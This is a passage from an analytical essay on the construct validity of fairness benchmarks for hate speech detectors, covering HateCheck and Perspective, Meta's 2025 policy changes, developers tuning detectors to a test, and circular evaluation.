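where the subscripts stand for the two kinds of post and r is the share of wrong flags that end in lasting removal. Suppose developers bring both false positive rates to 3% but r is 20% for posts about the group and 5% for others. The site still loses four times as many harmless posts about the group, and the benchmark shows no gap at all.

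The harm from missed hate depends on how many people see the post. Suppose a detector misses 30% of 1,000 attacks on women and 22% of 1,000 attacks on other groups. If site A recommends posts widely and each missed attack gets 500 views, the missed attacks on women get 40,000 more views than those on other groups. If site B removes each missed attack after five views because readers report it, the difference is 400 views.

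People also disagree about what exposure to hate speech does. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's decisions in two cases about posts on immigrants. The majority thought Meta could consider the cumulative effect of such posts on human rights. A minority thought removal was justified only for incitement to likely and imminent violence or discrimination. On the minority's view, many of the attacks that a detector misses don't do the kind of harm that justifies removal.

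### What would the benchmark have to measure?

Whether a benchmark gap can stand for practical harm is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what researchers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea from the social sciences into research on fair algorithms. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as fairness or a teacher's effectiveness, so they measure something observable and assume the two are linked.

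One of their examples comes from American healthcare. Some models choose patients for extra care by using predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. A model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong people, so tests of its predictions would not reveal the problem.

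Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. For a benchmark gap, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Is the result plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the test cover the kinds of unfairness in the claim, and only those? |
| Convergent validity | Do other sound tests of the same bias agree? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the gap mostly track something else, such as overall accuracy? |
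| Predictive validity | Does it predict anything outside the test, such as successful appeals? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it behave as theory suggests, for example by shrinking when developers balance the training data? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it? |

Validity is a matter of degree. A test can be valid enough for choosing which faults to investigate but too weak for estimating how many people had posts removed.

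Benchmark builders often skip these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the articles discussed validity and that definitions were often missing or contested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of four fairness tests for language models, which found severe weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured. Neither finding is specific to hate speech, but the same vagueness appears when researchers use a toxicity score to measure hate.

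### The case for relying on benchmarks

The best argument for a fairness benchmark is that, like a crash test, it can show that a product is unfit for release without estimating how much harm it would do. A car that collapses in a crash test shouldn't go on sale, even though the test doesn't estimate how many people will die in that model.

Matched sentences can also isolate a cause that would be hard to see in records of removed posts. When Wang and Song asked models to explain their decisions, one model, Hy4, classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed an attack on women. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, lowered Hy4's excess miss rate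 for women only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its decision, but this pattern gives developers something specific to fix.

A cause that has been isolated may be unimportant on a particular site if attacks on women rarely take this form there. That is a good reason to search the site's own posts for the fault, which is much easier once the cause is known.

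Benchmarks also take little work to run and can be repeated. A developer can run HateCheck's 3,728 sentences on every new version of a detector, whereas measuring missed hate in random posts can require hundreds of thousands of labels. However, researchers can compare results only if they know which version of the detector produced them. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how changes to Perspective affected earlier results by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models, although the models themselves were the same. Developers can avoid this problem by recording versions or using a detector they can download and keep.

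A benchmark can also reveal a fault before release, whereas data on real harm exist only after people have been harmed. Benchmark builders can test only for faults they have thought of, so a detector that passes may still have others, but that doesn't excuse releasing one that fails.

Finally, outsiders often have no better evidence than a benchmark, though that doesn't make weak evidence strong. The platform usually has the flags, review decisions and appeals that would settle whether a gap reflects harm in practice, and a large gap on a well-built benchmark is a fair reason to ask for them. If the platform refuses, the benchmark remains some of the best public evidence.

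### Mentions, authors and definitions

The first objection concerns content validity. Most benchmarks sort texts by the group they mention, so they can miss a gap between groups of authors, such as one caused by dialect.

Defenders of measuring bias by mention can answer that when a site removes ordinary discussion of Muslims, everyone who takes part loses something, whatever their religion. Measuring it by authorship requires knowing which groups the writers belong to. Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring people's race or gender from other data is likely to cause harm, and prefer self-reports. A platform could ask volunteers to state their group and then compare how often it wrongly removes each group's posts. Until it does, researchers should describe a gap between posts that mention different groups as a gap by mention, not by authorship.

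The reference labels also follow one definition of hate speech, which may differ from the site's. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 HateCheck cases wrong, when about three would be expected by chance. Twenty-four of them abused an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, as in "She should be killed." HateCheck labels this sentence non-hateful because it attacks no protected group. A site that bans threats would be right to flag it, but HateCheck would count that as a false positive.

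A benchmark's labels can conflict with its own definition of hate speech. HateCheck labels attacks on immigrants as hateful, but its written definition doesn't list immigration status. When Wang and Song added that definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. The benchmark counts these misses as errors, even though the model followed the definition literally.

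### How a rule change creates errors

Meta's new rules of 7 January 2025 show how quickly labels can become outdated. Meta rewrote its section on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The new version added an exception allowing claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose a benchmark from 2024 has 1,000 posts about gay people and 1,000 about a religious group. In each set, 300 posts are hateful, and 60 of those call the group mentally ill. A detector catches 240 of the 300, including all 60, and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 harmless posts. Researchers then relabel the posts under the new rules:

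| Posts and rules | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people, old rules | 35 of 700 (5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Gay people, new rules | 95 of 760 (12.5%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
| Religious group, old and new rules | 35 of 700 (5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

The detector makes the same decisions before and after the change, but its false positive and false negative rates now both look worse for posts about gay people. False positives normally suggest that a site is silencing people who discuss a group, but the new ones here are insults to gay people that the detector still removes. If developers retrained the detector to close this gap, gay users would see more abuse.

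Researchers who keep the old labels would find no gap. But if Meta updated its detector to follow the new rules, the same benchmark would show it missing more attacks on gay people, even though Meta would consider those decisions correct. The digital rights group EFF criticised Meta for applying its looser standard selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Measuring the detector's errors against the policy can't test this criticism, because the criticism is of the policy itself.

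Some benchmark labels become uncertain when a platform changes its rules. Sharma (2025), in *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups*, lists examples that Meta deleted from its rules on dehumanising speech, including references to women as household objects and to Black people as farm equipment. The general rule may still cover these examples, so annotators could reasonably disagree about how to label such posts.

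The best reply to the objection about definitions is that many labels stay the same when a policy changes. According to Fortune, Meta continued to prohibit Holocaust denial. The Oversight Board found that the January revisions did not change the outcome of its cases about posts on gender identity. Researchers can label each post under several policies and report which gaps appear under all of them. If a gap depends on one rule, they should report the rule with it.

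Meta also changed how it enforced its rules. According to EFF, it planned to add staff for appeals and stop relying on automated systems to flag every piece of content. These changes could reduce wrongful removals without altering a detector's benchmark results, but they could also leave more hate online. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven consequences around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

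### Do simple bias tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of predictive validity for language models in *Bias in Language Models*. They started with a standard gender bias test that gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities that the next word will be male or female. They then had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and short texts for English learners, using the same 40 occupations.

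For each task, they calculated how far the model was from an even split between men and women, which gender it favoured overall and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes. Across seven models, the rank correlations between the standard test and the realistic tasks ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, and none was statistically significant. In nine comparisons, the model that was least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on the corresponding realistic task.

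The study shows that nobody should assume the standard test predicts the others, but with only seven models it can't rule out a useful relationship. A correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Picking at random among seven models would produce no matches in nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time. For two of the three measures, Lum and colleagues treated the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that strongly favoured women could rank as the least biased.

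The finding applies only partly to hate speech detectors. Lum and colleagues compared the probability of one word with the content of a whole story, whereas a detector reads and scores a text both in a test and in use. The evidence on detectors is also better than the average of 0.12 might suggest, since tests on templates and on real comments gave broadly the same result, that Perspective over-flagged posts about gay people. A closer parallel is Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' finding that word-embedding tests failed to predict bias in detectors.

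The warning is more relevant when a site uses a general-purpose language model that reads a long policy and a whole conversation before deciding. A benchmark that asks the same model for a yes or no on one sentence may then be poor at predicting bias on the site. Lum and colleagues also found that bias on one realistic task barely predicted bias on another, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18. If hate speech detectors behave similarly, even a careful study of one site may not show which detector would be fairest on another.

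In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 language models. A benchmark's gender ranking was more like its own race ranking than like the gender rankings from other benchmarks. Gender bias tests should rank models similarly if they measure the same thing, so this suggests that a test's design can affect its ranking more than the group it covers does.

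They also found that one popular bias test, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning. For example, a BBQ question might say only that Maria and John often go to the gym, then ask who is strong. The answer "John" may reflect gender bias or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15.

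Fairness benchmarks for detectors have a similar weakness, because ranking detectors by gap would partly rank them by accuracy. Suppose one detector misses 20% of attacks on one group and 10% of attacks on another, while a more accurate one misses 4% and 2%. The gap falls from 10 points to 2, although both detectors are twice as likely to miss attacks on the first group as on the second. The smaller gap is progress because it means less extra abuse for the first group, but it isn't evidence that the more accurate detector treats the groups more equally.

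### When developers aim at the test

Consequential validity covers what people do with a measurement. Developers who know the test may fix the detector's errors only for the words it contains, as happened to some extent with Perspective. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts about gay people, and a benchmark's word list covers 60% of those posts. The developers add training examples for the listed words and cut the false positive rate for the covered posts to 4%. The benchmark now reports 4%, but the true rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%, because the detector still wrongly flags 20% of posts with unlisted phrases such as "same-sex couple".

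The repair was still worth making because it nearly halved the false positives. Testers can find out how widely the improvement holds by keeping some test words and sentences secret and replacing them regularly.

Readers may also treat a small gap as proof of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach warn that labelling a system "fair" can lead people to adopt it without further scrutiny. Small test sets rarely justify that confidence. This is arguably the reader's error rather than a flaw in the test, but builders can make it less likely by publishing uncertainty intervals and listing what they didn't test.

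Evaluation can become circular when researchers stop checking the measure itself, as happened with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 of the papers in their review by how they used the tool. Perspective was a detector under test in 83 papers, while researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. Some of the field's most influential datasets took their labels from Perspective, and researchers then used it to judge models trained on those labels.

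Suppose Perspective wrongly labels 100 of 1,000 harmless posts about gay people as toxic. If those labels are used to score other detectors, one that copies them gets a perfect score, while one that correctly marks the 100 posts as harmless appears to miss 100 toxic posts. If developers also remove those posts from a language model's training data, the model has fewer harmless examples to learn from, and developers can't use Perspective to detect the loss.

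Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of the systems it evaluates. Their evidence for this loop comes from examples and the literature review, and they say its overall effect still needs to be quantified. They note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors could be worse.

Before Perspective's shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new detectors with Perspective on old data, but they won't be able to change a word in a text and see how Perspective's score changes. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible. If the same language model labeled a benchmark and served as the detector, the evaluation would again be circular, because it would test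 the model against its own labels.

### When the inference is sound

A benchmark gap is good evidence that a site makes more mistakes about one group if the labels follow the site's current rules, the test uses its actual detector and threshold, and the texts resemble what people post there. The gap should also be too large to be due to chance and reappear on texts the developers couldn't have trained on. If some of these conditions fail, the gap may still reflect a real fault in the detector, but the site's users may rarely encounter it.

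Whether those mistakes do harm depends on what the site does next. If it deletes flagged posts automatically and few authors appeal, nearly all of the gap in false positives becomes a gap in wrongly deleted posts. If people review the flags, researchers need the reviewers' decisions for each group, because review can shrink the gap or widen it. To judge the harm from missed hate speech, they need to know how many people saw it. To claim that members of a group lose more posts, they need to know which posts those members wrote.

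A finding of no gap is harder to rely on, because the test may have missed the relevant words and later steps can introduce their own inequality. The operator can check those steps by following wrongly flagged posts about each group through review and appeal. If 20% of these posts stay removed, following about 400 per group would be enough to measure that rate to within 4 percentage points.
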